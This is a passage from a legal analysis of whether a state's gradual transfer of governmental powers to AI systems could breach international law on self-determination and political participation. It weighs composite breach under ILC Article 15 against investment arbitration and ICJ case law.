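The claimant's first reply is that the voters did not knowingly approve the combined result. Under Principle IX of resolution 1541, a people that integrates with another state must act "with full knowledge of the change in their status", in an impartial vote with universal adult suffrage. This standard is stricter than the one for free association, perhaps because integration is harder to undo. Voters in State R answered six separate questions over six years. Someone who approved automated tax decisions in 2027, with an appeal to a human, did not approve the arrangement in place by 2033. The campaign material would be important evidence of what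 voters knew. If the government had published the whole plan in 2027, or had asked voters in 2033 to approve the combined effect, this objection would be much weaker.

The other reply is that later voters may be unable to undo the amendment. Suppose 55% approve it in 2033 and 75% want to repeal it ten years later. If parliament reflects their wishes exactly, 225 members support repeal, 15 fewer than required. Rousseau made a similar argument in *The Social Contract*, that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children. Every entrenched clause binds people who never voted for it, as constitutional lawyers will object, but most such clauses protect the means by which a later majority can govern, such as elections and courts. State R's amendment protects an arrangement that removes government from the majority's control.

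In Variant B, I expect the consent to hold for the first five transfers, unless the vote itself was unfair. The amendment is the only step for which the claimant has a good answer to a referendum.

Variant C changes the case more, because State S controls the company that runs the systems. Foreign domination is within the traditional scope of the right to self-determination, so the claimant no longer depends entirely on the broad view. The Chagos reasoning also applies more easily. If State S used the systems to draft the bills that enlarged its company's role, or to shape the advice that members of parliament received, then parliament consented while partly under the influence of the state that benefited.

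The claimant could bring this case against both states. According to the Human Rights Committee, states must not interfere in other states' internal affairs in ways that harm the exercise of self-determination. State S is itself bound by that obligation, and State R must respect its own people's right when it chooses a contractor. The case would still depend on proof of interference. A foreign supplier that follows State R's instructions does not dominate anyone, and many states already buy essential services from companies owned by foreign governments. The comparison with foreign rule would also be convincing only if State R could not end the contract in practice.

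### What scholars have said about AI and self-determination

The little research on this subject mostly concerns other situations. *Self-determination in the age of algorithmic warfare* (Lahmann, 2025) contains the most developed argument. Lahmann writes that the Israeli military uses machine learning to find unusual behaviour among Palestinians, which requires constantly collecting data from cameras, drones, phones and online activity. The law of war requires armies to verify their targets, and he argues that this gives the military a justification for ever more surveillance. In his view, people who live under such systems cannot gather and act together spontaneously, and so they lose the ability to form a political will.

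Lahmann's reading of self-determination as a procedural right needs a defence, because traditional doctrine concerns outcomes, such as independence or autonomy. He argues that a right to choose a political status makes no sense unless the people can first work out what it wants. He cites Nicholas Tsagourias and Jens David Ohlin, who made related arguments about foreign interference in elections. Ohlin held that self-determination requires protecting the public deliberation that comes before a vote.

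The claimant against State R can use this reasoning to show that the right to self-determination doesn't end once a people has its own state. But Lahmann, Tsagourias and Ohlin are concerned with how a people forms its will, and State R's people can still meet, argue, protest and vote, even though what they decide has little effect on the government. The claimant therefore has to extend the procedural argument and say that a right to form a political will includes some means of carrying it out. This extension seems natural, but none of the three needed it for the situation he was writing about.

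*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) links self-determination to a people's culture and economic development. Kriebitz and colleagues worry about AI that reproduces or distorts cultural knowledge, and about communities that miss its benefits. This could support a claim about the "development" half of Article 1, for example if State R's budget system deprived a region or a minority language of funds. Such a claim would not cover a case in which the AI systems spend money well and nobody can overrule them. Kriebitz and colleagues also note that some Western states hesitate to accept the right to development as binding, which makes that right a poor foundation for a claim that is already novel.

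Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, argues that existing human rights law lacks norms that fit AI, and proposes seven principles for a new instrument. His concerns include manipulation, accountability and the place of human decisions. He also cautions against relying too much on courts and expert bodies to reinterpret old treaties, and against overloading rights that their drafters created for other purposes. The claimant's broad reading of self-determination in the case against State R is open to this criticism. For now, Shany prefers informal standards, which would guide governments but would give a claimant no binding duty to plead.

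### Other obligations the claimant could choose

| Obligation | Does it fit State R? | Is it peremptory? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | On the broad view | At least under foreign occupation |
| Covenant Article 25, political participation | Yes, from 2030 | No |
| Council of Europe AI convention, Article 5 | Yes, if State R is bound by it | No |
| Ban on apartheid | Only if one racial group dominates another | Yes |
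| Ban on slavery | Only if someone treats people as property | Yes |

Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs, directly or through freely chosen representatives, and to vote in genuine periodic elections. Because every citizen holds this right, nobody can argue that it applies only to colonies. In its General Comment 25 (1996), the Human Rights Committee said that public affairs include legislative, executive and administrative power at every level. It also said that when citizens take part through representatives, Article 25 implies that those representatives "do in fact exercise governmental power" and answer for it through elections.

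That sentence fits the facts of State R very closely. Its citizens elect 300 members, but from 2031 an AI system's budget takes effect even if 199 of them object. The claimant could compare how many decisions representatives changed before and after each transfer, and would not need a theory about peoples or political status.

State R has two answers. The first is that Article 25 allows reasonable restrictions, and governments have always delegated technical decisions. The second is that parliament chose the arrangement and can still object to a budget or reclaim a power. Both answers are plausible for tax assessments, but much less so for the whole budget. A claimant might argue that the transfer of 2031 breached Article 25 by itself. If a court agreed, the claimant would win on that transfer without adding it to the others. The worked case assumes that none of the six transfers is unlawful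 alone, but in a real dispute a lawyer would make this argument first.

The disadvantage is that Article 25 protects individual citizens under a treaty, and states have not accepted it as a peremptory norm. A successful claim would therefore establish an ordinary breach, without the additional consequences of a serious breach under Article 40.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has written a treaty that directly addresses AI and democracy. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and states outside Europe can join. Under Article 5, parties must adopt or maintain measures that seek to ensure that nobody uses AI systems to undermine the "integrity, independence and effectiveness" of democratic institutions and processes,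 including the separation of powers and the independence of judges.

The word "effectiveness" helps the claimant, because State R's parliament still exists in law but has lost much of its effect. But a duty to adopt measures that "seek to ensure" a result is weaker than a duty to achieve it. State R could point to its appeals, its 150 officials and its procedure for taking powers back as such measures. It could also deny that it "uses" AI to undermine parliament, because its purpose is faster administration. The claimant would reply that the measures must be a serious attempt to achieve the result, and that they can't be when State R has cut the staff who carry them out by 96%.

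Article 5 binds State R only if the convention is in force and State R has joined it. The convention comes into force about three months after it has five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign, but a signature alone doesn't create a duty to comply with Article 5. The Council's treaty office publishes the current list of ratifications, which the claimant would have to check against the date of each transfer.

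The bans on apartheid and slavery are peremptory, but they have the opposite weakness, because each covers only a specific kind of domination. The 1973 Apartheid Convention defines apartheid as inhuman acts committed to establish and maintain one racial group's domination over another. State R's systems, however, reduce everyone's control. The apartheid ban could become relevant if the systems consistently denied one racial group benefits, contracts and public office, but the claimant would also have to prove that domination was the purpose. A biased system that nobody had corrected would more likely breach the ordinary rules against discrimination.

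The 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery as the exercise of powers of ownership over a person. A citizen who cannot change the budget has lost political power, but she can still leave her job, move house and keep her wages. Calling her a slave would confuse political subjection with ownership, and the exaggeration would make the rest of the claim easier to dismiss.

A careful claimant would therefore plead Article 25 of the Covenant alongside Article 1, and Article 5 of the AI convention where it applies. Evidence that elected representatives no longer exercise power would support both Covenant claims, so adding Article 25 would require little extra evidence. A judge who doubts that a government can violate its own people's self-determination could then still find a breach of Article 25 from 2030 onwards.

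## Pleading a composite breach under Article 15

Self-determination and Article 25 of the Covenant both partly fit State R's situation, but on the facts assumed here no single transfer breaches either. The claimant needs a rule that lets a judge consider the six transfers together, and Article 15 of the ILC Articles is the obvious candidate. It applies where a state breaches an obligation through a series of actions or omissions "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The breach occurs with the act that, taken with the others, is sufficient to constitute the wrong. That act need not be the last in the series.

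Courts have seldom used Article 15. In the United Nations collection of 2012, it takes up four pages, including its commentary and extracts from decisions that refer to it, while the article on necessity takes up nineteen. A claimant would therefore have to argue mainly from the commentary and the drafting records.

### Composite and simple obligations

The International Law Commission's commentary limits Article 15 to obligations that "concern some aggregate of conduct and not individual acts as such". Its examples are genocide, apartheid, crimes against humanity, systematic racial discrimination, and systematic discrimination that a trade agreement prohibits. The list ends with "etc.", which leaves room for other obligations, but it does not mention self-determination.

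James Crawford, the special rapporteur who guided the Articles to adoption, used genocide to explain a composite breach to a colleague in May 1999. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2574th meeting* (1999) records him as saying that the first murder of a person of a given race is not enough to establish genocide. If similar murders follow and become systematic, the series is genocide, and the genocide began with the first murder.

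A state can also breach a simple obligation many times. If its police torture fifty prisoners, it has breached the ban on torture fifty times, but the repetition does not create an additional breach. Apartheid differs in kind from individual acts of racial discrimination because, according to the Commission, the cumulative conduct is the essence of the wrong. Whether a breach is composite therefore depends on how the obligation describes what it forbids, not on the number of acts.

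For State R this matters a great deal, because repeating lawful conduct cannot breach a simple obligation. Fifty lawful arrests are still lawful.

*Fait continu, fait composé et fait complexe* (Distefano 2006) discusses Eric Wyler's test for distinguishing a composite act from a mere practice. A composite act breaches a different rule from any that its component acts breach, whereas a mere practice breaches the same rule repeatedly. A speaker at the International Law Commission used similar reasoning in 1978, giving the example of a state obliged to let another state's nationals take part in exploiting a natural resource. Expropriating one of them might break some other rule but would not breach this obligation. Only a series of expropriations that reduced their participation to virtually nothing would breach it. The speaker called the series "a different act" that breached a different obligation.

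State R's case has the same structure as this example. Each transfer left the people with some control, but the claimant says the series left them with almost none.

### What makes up a breach and what proves it

A claimant may need evidence of many acts to prove a breach that consists of only one. Suppose a tax office refuses a refund to a foreign company, and the file alone does not show whether the refusal was discriminatory. If the office paid 38 of 40 domestic companies in the same position and none of 12 foreign ones, the pattern shows that it was. The breach is still the single refusal. The Commission makes this point about racial discrimination in paragraph 6 of its commentary.

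An earlier version of Article 15 referred to the moment when a series was "established". According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2605th meeting* (1999), the Drafting Committee replaced this with "constitute", because "established" could confuse evidence of conduct with a description of it.

Lawyers still confuse a series of acts that proves a breach with a series that is itself the breach. In *Feldman v. Mexico* (2002), an investment claim under the North American Free Trade Agreement, the arbitrator Covarrubias Bravo wrote in dissent that single events cannot prove the discrimination the agreement forbids, and that proof requires composite acts showing a systematic practice. Distefano quotes the passage as a sign that the concept of a composite act has gained acceptance. But a single event could amount to discrimination even if it is poor evidence of it.

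The claimant against State R has to sort the facts in the same way. The override rates, the failed appeals and the automation of private firms are evidence. The staff cut of 2032 could be evidence or part of the breach. It is part of the breach if the claimant argues that State R took away people's control partly by removing the officials who exercised it. If the complaint is about the 2033 amendment, and the claimant cites the cut only to show that parliament could not use the procedure for taking powers back, then the cut is evidence. A claimant who treats five transfers only as evidence that the sixth was unlawful is alleging one unlawful act, and Article 15 does not apply.

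### Can lawful acts add up to a wrongful one?

The wording of Article 15 favours the claimant because it describes only the aggregate as wrongful, not the individual "actions or omissions". In paragraph 9 of the commentary, the International Law Commission adds that this "does not exclude the possibility" that every act in the series is also wrongful under another obligation. The Commission would have no reason to call this a possibility if it were a requirement. Enrique Candioti, who chaired the Drafting Committee, went further in July 1999. According to the Commission's record of his report, a single act has to be part of a series to be wrongful.

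Roberto Ago, the special rapporteur who designed the first draft of the Articles, considered only series in which each act was unlawful when he lectured at The Hague in 1939. By 1978, Distefano reports, he accepted that some or even all of the acts might be lawful. Distefano gives the example of a treaty in which a state agrees, in general terms, to let another state's nationals set up businesses on its territory. The state would breach the treaty by systematically rejecting applications, even though no single rejection would be a breach.

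State R can argue that each act in the series must itself be wrongful. Most of the Commission's examples consist of acts that are already unlawful, such as killings. Paragraph 8 of the commentary refers to "the whole series of wrongful acts", and Candioti used the same phrase. State R could also object that counting lawful acts is unfair, because a government that lawfully automated tax decisions in 2027, with a right of appeal, would learn six years later that it had taken the first step in a serious violation.

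The phrase in paragraph 8 is probably loose drafting, since it conflicts with the text of the article. The complaint about fairness is less serious than it sounds, because only State R could complete the series. A government that foresaw the result could have stopped after the third transfer or kept its staff, and the tax system of 2027 would have remained lawful. Lawful acts can therefore form part of a composite breach.

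In the established cases, however, the measures share a purpose that State R's transfers lack. The Genocide Convention covers deliberately inflicting on a group conditions of life "calculated to bring about its physical destruction". The Apartheid Convention covers legislative measures "calculated to prevent" a racial group from taking part in a country's political, social, economic and cultural life. A cut in food rations or a new rule on voter registration may look ordinary by itself, but under these treaties the purpose it shares with the other measures makes it part of an international crime. State R's transfers had ordinary purposes, such as speed and lower costs, so the claimant has to find something else that joins them.

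### The obstacle in *Ireland v. United Kingdom*

State R's lawyers would rely above all on a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. In 1971 the authorities in Northern Ireland began to detain suspected members of the Irish Republican Army without trial. Interrogators subjected fourteen detainees to five techniques: hooding, standing for hours against a wall, continuous noise, deprivation of sleep, and deprivation of food and drink. Ireland brought a case against the United Kingdom, complaining of a practice of ill-treatment as well as individual incidents. In 1978 the Court found that the treatment was inhuman and degrading but did not amount to torture.

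The idea of a practice mattered mainly for procedure. Victims normally have to try the domestic courts before an international court will hear their case. Because Ireland complained of a practice, it did not have to show that each detainee had done so. The Court described a practice as an accumulation of identical or analogous breaches, numerous and connected enough to form a pattern or system. But it said, in a passage that the International Law Commission quotes and emphasises, that a practice "does not of itself constitute a violation separate from such breaches".

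The Commission's account of the case mistakenly refers to breaches of Article VII of the Genocide Convention, which deals with extradition. The case concerned Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The error does not affect the Commission's point, but a claimant who quotes the passage should correct it before State R does.

State R relies on the judgment, in which Ireland proved many breaches but the Court refused to count the pattern as a further breach. State R argues that the claimant against it has proved no breaches, so there are none to accumulate into a composite one.

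The claimant can answer that the Court was interpreting a rule about the treatment of individuals. Article 3 protects each detainee from each act of ill-treatment and does not describe a wrong made up of many acts. Immediately after discussing the case, the Commission itself draws a contrast with crimes against humanity, where the composite act is a violation separate from the individual human rights violations within it.

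*Ireland v. United Kingdom* therefore defeats the claim only if self-determination works like Article 3. The case does mean, however, that the claimant gains nothing by calling the six transfers a "practice" or a "pattern". Distefano rejects Wyler's test as too strict and argues that repeated violations of a single rule can also form a composite act. Even if he is right, this would not help the claimant, because State R's first five transfers would not be violations.

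### How the Commission narrowed the category

Ago had defined a composite act as a series of similar acts that a state commits in separate cases. The version the Commission adopted on first reading in 1996 also referred to separate cases, but it did not specify whether the obligation itself had to describe a series.

When the International Law Commission returned to the draft in 1999, some members doubted that it needed a category of composite acts. Gerhard Hafner found the examples unconvincing. In the Commission's record of the debate, he imagines a state that must give foreign students free access to its universities. If it turns away one student, that student may have to go to the local courts first. If it turns away every student from a particular country, that country is affected and might complain directly. Hafner thought it was hard to say when the refusals became a composite act,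 and he wanted the Articles to define the term.

Robert Rosenstock thought questions of timing required careful analysis of the primary rules rather than "fitting the facts into fancy boxes", and his caution applies to a claimant pleading a composite breach.

In 1982 the Belgian jurist Jean Salmon had already called the "complex" state act a contestable notion in the title of an article, the only academic work that the Commission cites in its commentary on Article 15. A complex act meant several decisions in one case, such as a ministry's refusal of a permit that the courts then uphold. The Commission dropped that category in 1999 and kept composite acts. State R might still present Salmon as a critic of judging any series together, but his later work on composite acts is more favourable to the claimant. Distefano quotes his remark that the quantitative appears as a transposition of the qualitative,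 which means roughly that enough of something can make it a different thing.

The Commission kept composite acts but defined them more narrowly. According to the International Law Commission's record, Candioti explained that the new text applied only where the primary rule "defined the wrong by reference to a systematic or composite character". A judge can therefore no longer infer a composite breach from a state's conduct alone.

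The change helps the claimant in another respect. A tax system, a staff cut and a constitutional amendment are not very similar, so under Ago's definition State R could have argued that they did not form the required kind of series. Article 15 does not require the acts to be similar or to arise in separate cases.

Distefano regrets some of the simplification and argues that the Commission's category should also cover systematic violations of rules that are not themselves systematic. This is attractive in his example of the business treaty, which promises access in general terms without mentioning systematic refusals. Still, the Drafting Committee explained its choice clearly and the Commission adopted its wording, so a cautious claimant would assume that the narrow reading is correct.

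### Is self-determination defined in aggregate?

The claimant can make a respectable case that the right of self-determination covers the combined effect of a series of acts. A people determines its political status and pursues its development over time, through many institutions. No state could answer the Human Rights Committee's question about how the right works in practice by describing one statute. A government could deprive its people of control by weakening the courts, then the elections, then parliament's power over spending, even though each change might have a counterpart in some healthy democracy. If the right did not cover the combination, a government could avoid it altogether by acting gradually.

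All this shows that a judge has to look at the whole political system, but not that the obligation forbids only a series of acts. The Commission refers to an "aggregate of conduct", whereas the claimant's argument concerns an aggregate of institutions, which is what the right protects.

The cases also suggest that one act can be enough for a breach. The act was a separation of territory in the Chagos opinion and a coup in the Gambian case. By contrast, the International Law Commission says that there is no genocide until acts of killing or harm have accumulated.

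Suppose State R's parliament had adopted all six transfers on the same day in one statute. The six provisions could still be a series of separate acts, because the Commission accepts that the acts in a series may occur at the same time. Now suppose the statute had only one provision, which permanently transferred every power of parliament and government to the AI system. On the broad view of self-determination, that provision would plainly be a violation by itself, without any need to show a series.

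Self-determination is therefore better understood as protecting a condition, which is a people's real ability to choose and change how it is governed. A state breaches it by destroying that condition, whether in one step or several. Article 25 of the Covenant is similar, because the Human Rights Committee reads it as requiring that elected representatives actually exercise power. Of the obligations considered for State R, only the ban on apartheid is clearly composite, and it does not fit the facts.

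This conclusion rules out the claimant's easiest route to Article 15, but the claim can still succeed. Suppose a fishing treaty allows a state to catch 10,000 tonnes a year, and its fleet lands 100 tonnes on each trip. The first hundred trips are lawful. The next one breaches the treaty, although it is no larger than the others and would have been lawful earlier in the year. The claimant does not need Article 15 or proof of a plan, because a judge takes the earlier catches into account when assessing the last one.

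The claimant could similarly argue that the 2033 amendment was unlawful in the circumstances of the time. The same amendment might have been harmless in a country with enough officials to overrule the systems and a parliament in charge of the budget, but by 2033 State R had neither. This argument is consistent with the assumption that no transfer is unlawful "taken alone", because taking the amendment alone means ignoring the circumstances that make it unlawful.

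The disadvantage is that self-determination has no equivalent of the 10,000-tonne limit. State R would go through the transfers one at a time and argue that each changed too little. Parliament could still stop a budget after 2031, the staff cut left every legal power in place, and even the amendment allowed for reversal. The claimant would have to persuade the court that one of these steps put State R in breach. The earlier transfers would also remain lawful, however much they contributed to the result.

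If a court accepted that self-determination is defined in aggregate, the transfers together would make up the breach, which would run from the first transfer that counts toward it. The claimant would still have to identify the step that completed the breach, but would no longer have to show that this step was especially important. However, the claimant would have to prove that the transfers formed a series, which the argument about a protected condition does not require.

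A sensible claimant would therefore plead the loss of the condition first and Article 15 in the alternative. The alternative is worth including because the narrow reading is open to doubt. The 1978 example about natural resources also involved a condition, the participation of foreign nationals. A single nationalisation law could have ended that participation at once, yet the speaker still treated a series of expropriations as composite. The Commission later narrowed the category, but a judge might find the example more persuasive than Candioti's explanation, especially as the word "systematic" does not appear in Article 15.

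### What would join the six transfers into a series

The International Law Commission says the acts must be "part of a series", but it does not define a series or set a minimum number of acts. The number required depends on the primary rule's wording and purpose. Distefano describes the acts as having the same intention, content and effects. State R's transfers differ in content, so the claimant has to rely on intention or effects.

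A plan would be the best evidence that the transfers belong together. If a 2027 cabinet paper had listed all six and said that parliament's control would end by 2033, few judges would doubt the connection. Such a paper probably does not exist, because gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and his co-authors describe it, needs no plan. Requiring one would therefore exclude the cases that the claim is meant to cover.

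A policy is easier to prove. State R might have told every ministry to replace staff wherever an AI system was cheaper, and kept to that instruction under successive governments. Such a policy would connect the first transfers with the staff cut of 2032. It would explain the constitutional amendment less well, because protecting the systems from a later majority does not save money. The claimant should therefore examine the reasons ministers gave for the amendment. State R would reply that its policy was efficient administration. Whether that matters depends on the obligation, since genocide requires a particular intention and Article 1 of the Covenant does not mention one.

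If there was neither a plan nor a policy, the claimant can link the transfers only by their common effect, which is that each one reduced the people's ability to change what their government does. This describes State R best, but common effect alone doesn't limit which acts can be included in the series. An independent central bank, membership of a customs union and a long contract for a toll road also reduce that ability, so a claimant who went back forty years could assemble a series against almost any state.

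The *Phosphates in Morocco* case of 1938 suggests a limit. Italy complained to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the ICJ, that France had gradually taken control of Morocco's phosphates. Italy cited decrees of 1920 that created a monopoly, a decision of the mines department in 1925, and the Moroccan authorities' participation in a phosphate cartel in 1934. It had a practical reason to link these acts, because France had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for disputes about situations or facts after it ratified its declaration in 1931, eleven years after the decrees. Italy therefore argued that all the acts were "closely linked by the same design", in a pleading that Distefano quotes in French.

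The Court rejected the link between the monopoly and the cartel. The monopoly might have made it possible to join the cartel, but joining did not change the situation the monopoly had created or affect whether the monopoly was lawful. Distefano regrets that the Court did not say whether the idea of a composite act was sound in principle. Ago read the judgment as deciding only that the facts of the case did not fit that idea.

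This reasoning gives the claimant a workable test, which is that the later transfer should change the effect of the earlier ones. It isn't enough to show only that one transfer made the next one easier, as Sahoo's account of declining human skill would suggest. Most of State R's transfers pass this test.

| Transfer | How it affects the others, or they affect it |
|---|---|
| 2027: tax and benefit decisions | The right of appeal to a human is worth less after the staff cut |
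| 2028: public contracts | The staff cut leaves fewer people to overrule an award |
| 2029: drafting of bills | The AI drafts any government bill that would extend or repeal its own powers |
| 2031: budget | The AI proposes how much to spend on the officials who can overrule it |
| 2032: staff cut | Most tax, benefit and contract decisions go unchecked |
| 2033: amendment | Every earlier transfer becomes harder to reverse |

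Granting a central bank independence in 1998 would fail the test unless one of the transfers changed what that independence meant, for example by letting the AI system appoint the bank's governor. The test therefore excludes most ordinary delegation from the series.

The 2028 transfer has the weakest connection to the series. Later events affected it, but it had little effect on the other transfers, and losing control of procurement is a small part of losing control of a government. It would matter more if the system had awarded the contract for its own maintenance or, in Variant C, if it had favoured suppliers from State S. Without such evidence, the claimant should leave it out of the series and use it as background, because including it would add little to the claim and be easy for State R to attack.

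The series is shorter for the treaty claims because only the budget, the staff cut and the amendment came after State R joined the Covenant. These three acts did the most to reduce the people's control, though three may seem few compared with the killings that make up a genocide.

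## Cases in which a course of conduct was judged as a whole

No court has judged a series of transfers of power to AI, so the claimant has to rely on cases about other subjects. The most useful are those in which each measure was lawful by itself, because State R's main defence is that each transfer was lawful. Such cases are rare, and the best come from arbitration between foreign investors and the states in which they invested.

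### Harmless steps in investment arbitration

Many states have treaties that protect each other's investors. A typical treaty forbids a state from expropriating an investment without compensation and requires it to give investors "fair and equitable treatment". An investor who thinks a state has broken the treaty can usually take that state to arbitration.

A government can expropriate a power station with one decree. It can also leave the owner in possession and make the station worthless through price controls, taxes and refused permits. When it does this in steps, lawyers call it creeping expropriation.

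*Siemens v. Argentina* (2007) concerned a computer system for identity cards and immigration control, which Argentina had ordered from a Siemens subsidiary. After an election, the new government demanded different financial terms. It failed to conclude the provincial agreements that the project needed, and permanently suspended the system's two main components. In 2001 it ended the contract by decree under an emergency law. The decree provided for compensation, but Argentina never paid it.

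Argentina argued that each measure in a creeping expropriation must have an adverse effect of its own. The tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, agreed, but added that a step may do little harm and may be legal, provided that the process ends in expropriation. It called such a process a composite act and quoted Article 15.

On this reasoning, State R's tax and benefit system of 2027 could count towards a breach even though anyone affected could appeal to a human. The tribunal added that a process which stops before reaching that result is not an expropriation, so State R would not have been in breach if it had stopped early enough. The tribunal also disregarded delays and budget disputes that it did not need for its conclusion, which supports leaving the procurement transfer of 2028 out of the series.

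The award is weaker as authority, however, because the tribunal found that the 2001 decree was an expropriation even by itself, so its remarks about harmless steps were not essential to the result. No later body ruled on those remarks either. According to *Siemens v. Argentina* (2011), a case summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, Argentina requested annulment in 2007 and revision in 2008, and the proceedings were discontinued. Siemens had given up the award after a bribery scandal over the contract.

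ICSID's *Award* (2011) in *El Paso v. Argentina* is much better authority for the claimant. El Paso, a US energy company, owned shares in Argentine electricity and oil companies. After a history of currency crises, Argentina had calculated certain payments to power stations in dollars to attract foreign money. In the next crisis, the government converted these payments and many private contracts into pesos, capped the wholesale price of electricity and taxed oil exports. El Paso complained that the conversion had cut the payments to 40% of their original value. It sold its shares in 2003, after most of the companies had lost about 90% of their value by its own estimate.

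The tribunal rejected El Paso's claims of expropriation, discrimination and arbitrary treatment. It accepted that each measure could look like a reasonable response to a difficult economic situation, and found that none individually violated fair and equitable treatment. But it held that their cumulative effect did, because measures such as converting payments and capping prices had together completely changed the legal framework in which El Paso had invested. The tribunal called the series a composite act under Article 15 and a "creeping" violation of fair and equitable treatment. It cited *Société Générale v. Dominican Republic* (2008), in which another tribunal had said that acts "leading in the same direction" could together breach a treaty even if none did so alone.

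Argentina tried and failed to have the award annulled. The American Society of International Law reports that the reviewing committee found no violation of due process. Such a committee checks for serious defects, like a tribunal exceeding its powers, and does not decide whether the tribunal interpreted the law correctly. The committee therefore did not endorse the award's use of Article 15 by letting the award stand.

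*El Paso* resembles the case against State R in most relevant ways. Each measure was lawful on its own and had an ordinary purpose, and the tribunal didn't require a plan to harm investors. The decision also weakens the narrow reading of Article 15, under which the obligation itself must describe a systematic or composite wrong. The tribunal found a composite breach of fair and equitable treatment even though one outrageous act can breach that obligation, just as one coup can violate the right to self-determination.

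State R would answer that the tribunal did not explain how the wrong was "defined in aggregate", as Article 15 requires, and that an award binds only the parties to the dispute. Both points are correct, and a judge who had read the drafting records might well find them decisive. *El Paso* is a good reason to plead Article 15 in the alternative, but probably not as the main argument.

### Why it is easier to add up an investor's losses

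Tribunals applying investment rules look at what happened to the investor. In *Siemens*, the treaty covered measures equivalent to expropriation in their effects, so the tribunal considered it irrelevant whether Argentina had intended to expropriate. Such a rule makes it natural for a tribunal to consider the combined effect of several measures.

Suppose a power station is worth $100 million and a government adopts six measures, each of which removes a fifth of the remaining value. The station is then worth about $26 million. The owner can complain about the lost $74 million without showing which measure was decisive, because all six reduced the same quantity. The loss can be measured from the date of the investment to the date of a sale.

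A people's control over its government has no market price. State R's claimant can show that the staff who could overrule the systems fell from 4,000 to 150, and that taking a power back now requires 240 votes instead of 151, but these figures measure different things and cannot be added together. It would be better to compare what an ordinary majority could do before and after the series, because a judge can assess that difference without a common unit. In 2026, 151 of the 300 members could reject the budget, change who awarded contracts and reorganise the tax office. In 2034, 151 members can still amend or reject a bill, but they cannot stop a budget or take back any of the powers that State R has transferred.

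An investor also has a clear idea of what the state promised. The *El Paso* tribunal treated the dollar guarantees and similar assurances together as a special commitment that Argentina would not change the whole framework. State R made no such promise to its citizens when it automated tax claims. From 2030 the claimant could cite the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in which State R undertook to respect self-determination and political participation. State R would reply that the Covenant doesn't guarantee any particular system of government, whereas Argentina's electricity rules had specified the currency.

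The awards also leave open which measures belong to one series. The tribunal in *El Paso* joined measures because they damaged the same investor. Those measures would have failed the stricter test suggested by *Phosphates in Morocco*, under which a later measure must change the effect of the earlier ones. Converting electricity payments into pesos, for example, did not change the effect of a tax on oil exports. Damage to the same investor is a workable test for a company that bought shares on a known date, but almost everything a government does affects its people, so a similar test would exclude very little when the injured party is a whole population. The claimant should therefore keep the stricter test, even though *El Paso* would allow a looser one.

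In practice, a judge would probably also demand a stronger case against State R than a tribunal that only has to decide whether to compensate an energy company. An award against a state usually ends in a payment, and the state can keep its economic policy, whereas a ruling against State R would condemn the way the country governs itself.

### From policies to a breach of self-determination

The International Court of Justice's 2024 opinion on the occupied Palestinian territory concerns self-determination, the right on which the claimant mainly relies. The UN General Assembly had asked about Israel's policies and practices over several decades. The Court identified the main features of each policy and tested them against the rules that applied to it, without making findings on individual incidents. It then considered how the policies had affected the Palestinian people's right to self-determination.

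| Policy | What it breached by itself | Effect on self-determination |
|---|---|---|
| Settling Israeli civilians in the territory | Fourth Geneva Convention | Broke up the people's territory |
| Annexing large parts of the territory | Ban on acquiring territory by force | Took territory from the people |
| Exploiting natural resources | Law of occupation | Deprived the people of its resources |
| Discriminatory rules on residence, movement and demolition | Human rights treaties | Separated communities and held back their development |

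The Court added that the violation was worse because the policies had deprived the Palestinian people of its right to self-determination for decades. It concluded, without relying on Article 15, that Israel's "unlawful policies and practices" breached its obligation to respect that right.

The claimant would like a judge to approach State R in the same way, by describing each transfer and then asking how the transfers together have affected the people's ability to determine its political status. The opinion shows that a court can answer that question for a set of very different measures. It also supports the view that self-determination protects a condition, since the Court examined the people's situation and did not need a theory about series of acts.

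But each policy in the table was already unlawful under a rule other than self-determination, so the Court did not have to decide whether lawful policies with the same effects would have breached that right. State R could argue that the opinion allows a judge to add together only unlawful acts, and the claimant would struggle to refute this from the text.

The Court's finding on Israel's continued presence may be more useful. International law treats occupation as temporary and does not forbid it as such. The Court held that Israel's presence had nevertheless become unlawful because Israel had abused its position by annexing territory, asserting permanent control and continuing to frustrate self-determination. The claimant could argue that State R's amendment of 2033 likewise made a tolerable arrangement permanent. The comparison is limited because annexation, unlike a four-fifths rule, is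 illegal however a state carries it out.

### Proving a pattern in *Ukraine v. Russia*

After Russia took control of Crimea in 2014, Ukraine accused it of a campaign of racial discrimination against Crimean Tatars and ethnic Ukrainians there, in breach of the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination. Ukraine's complaints included violence, police raids, a ban on a representative body and changes in schools. In its judgment of 31 January, the International Court of Justice (2024) set two conditions for a pattern of racial discrimination. There must be a significant number of individual acts that each amount to racial discrimination, and those acts must together constitute a pattern.

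If the same test applied to self-determination, the claim against State R would fail at once, because none of the first five transfers is itself a violation. The pattern in Ukraine's case, like the "practice" in *Ireland v. United Kingdom*, consisted of breaches. It also had a similar procedural use, because Ukraine, in complaining about a pattern, did not have to show that the victims had first tried the local courts.

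Charlesworth (2024), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Charlesworth*, explained that the Court looked for a pattern only because Ukraine had alleged one. A single discriminatory act against one victim breaches the Convention even without a pattern. She added that one measure can create a pattern, such as a law that affects an indefinite number of people, and that different kinds of acts can form a pattern together. The last point helps the claimant, whose series combines a tax system with a constitutional amendment. But Charlesworth was writing about acts of discrimination, so her opinion does not help with a series whose individual acts are lawful.

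The Court considered Ukraine's complaints by category. On violence, Ukraine relied on 13 incidents and on United Nations reports, which counted at least 42 victims of enforced disappearance between March 2014 and June 2018. The Court accepted that several of the incidents had happened, but found that the victims' political opposition to Russia could explain any greater effect on the two groups. Because the Convention does not cover political opinion, the violence could not contribute to a pattern.

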